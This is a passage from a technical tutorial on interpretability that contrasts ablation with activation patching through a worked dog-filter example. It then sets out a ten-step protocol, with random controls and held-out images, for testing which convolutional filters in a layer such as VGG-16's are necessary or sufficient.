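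Different interventions can also give different answers because they measure different things. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, compares ablation with patching, in which an experimenter inserts a component's output from another input. In a simplified model where components simply add up, let β be the weight that the score gives to the component's output:

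change from patching = β · (output on the other input − output on this input)

change from ablation = −β · (output on this input)

Suppose a dog filter outputs 0 for a photograph of a cat and 5 for one of a dog. On the cat photograph, ablating the filter changes nothing, while patching in its value from the dog photograph adds 5β to the dog score. If the filter instead outputs 5 for every photograph, ablating it subtracts 5β from the dog score and patching changes nothing. The methods disagree because ablation measures how much the score depends on the filter's present output, while patching measures how much the filter distinguishes the two photographs.

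A large drop in performance justifies calling a filter necessary if it clearly exceeds the drop from equally large changes elsewhere in the layer, measured on images not used to select the filter. A small drop after removing one filter is weaker evidence that the filter is unimportant, because redundancy, compensation by other filters or a saturated metric could each produce it.

### A protocol for one layer

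The following test needs no retraining and suits a layer such as the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, which has 512 filters. An experimenter can save the layer's feature maps once and rerun only the later layers for each ablation.

1. Write down the claim before looking at any results: the behaviour, the images, the replacement value, the number of filters to remove (say 20) and the smallest drop that would count as damage.

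2. Split the images at random into a selection half and a test half, with every class in both.

3. Check the intervention. The chosen maps should hold the replacement value after the ReLU, the other maps should be unchanged, and a gain of 1 should reproduce the original output exactly. In a residual network, decide whether to silence the filter's contribution or the whole channel.

4. Score all the filters on the selection half and take the top 20. If the claim concerns one class, use a score for that class.

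5. On the test half, remove the 20 filters one at a time and then together. Record overall accuracy, accuracy for each class, the log-probability of the correct class and its rank. Repeat with the mean as the replacement value if the first run used zeros. A result that appears only with zeros may come from the replacement value.

6. Remove 1,000 random sets of 20 from the other 492 filters. Match each set to the top 20 by the average squared change that removal makes to the layer's output. If *n* of the sets do at least as much damage as the top 20, the p-value is (*n* + 1)/1,001. If the top filters have no equals in size, report that the control is incomplete.

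7. Keep only the top 20 and ablate the other 492, to test sufficiency. Check that the network doesn't simply give the same answer to every image.

8. With the top 20 removed, use the selection half to measure the effect of removing each remaining filter. Those whose effect has grown most are candidate backups. Remove them from the intact network on the test half, first alone and then with the top 20, and compare the results with those for random filters.

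9. Give the bottom-ranked filters random gains between 0 and 1, many times over. If the output changes noticeably, at least some of them are not dispensable, whatever their scores.

10. Repeat the whole test on a second copy of the network trained from different starting weights. The filters will have different numbers, so compare the size of the effects and the kinds of filter involved.
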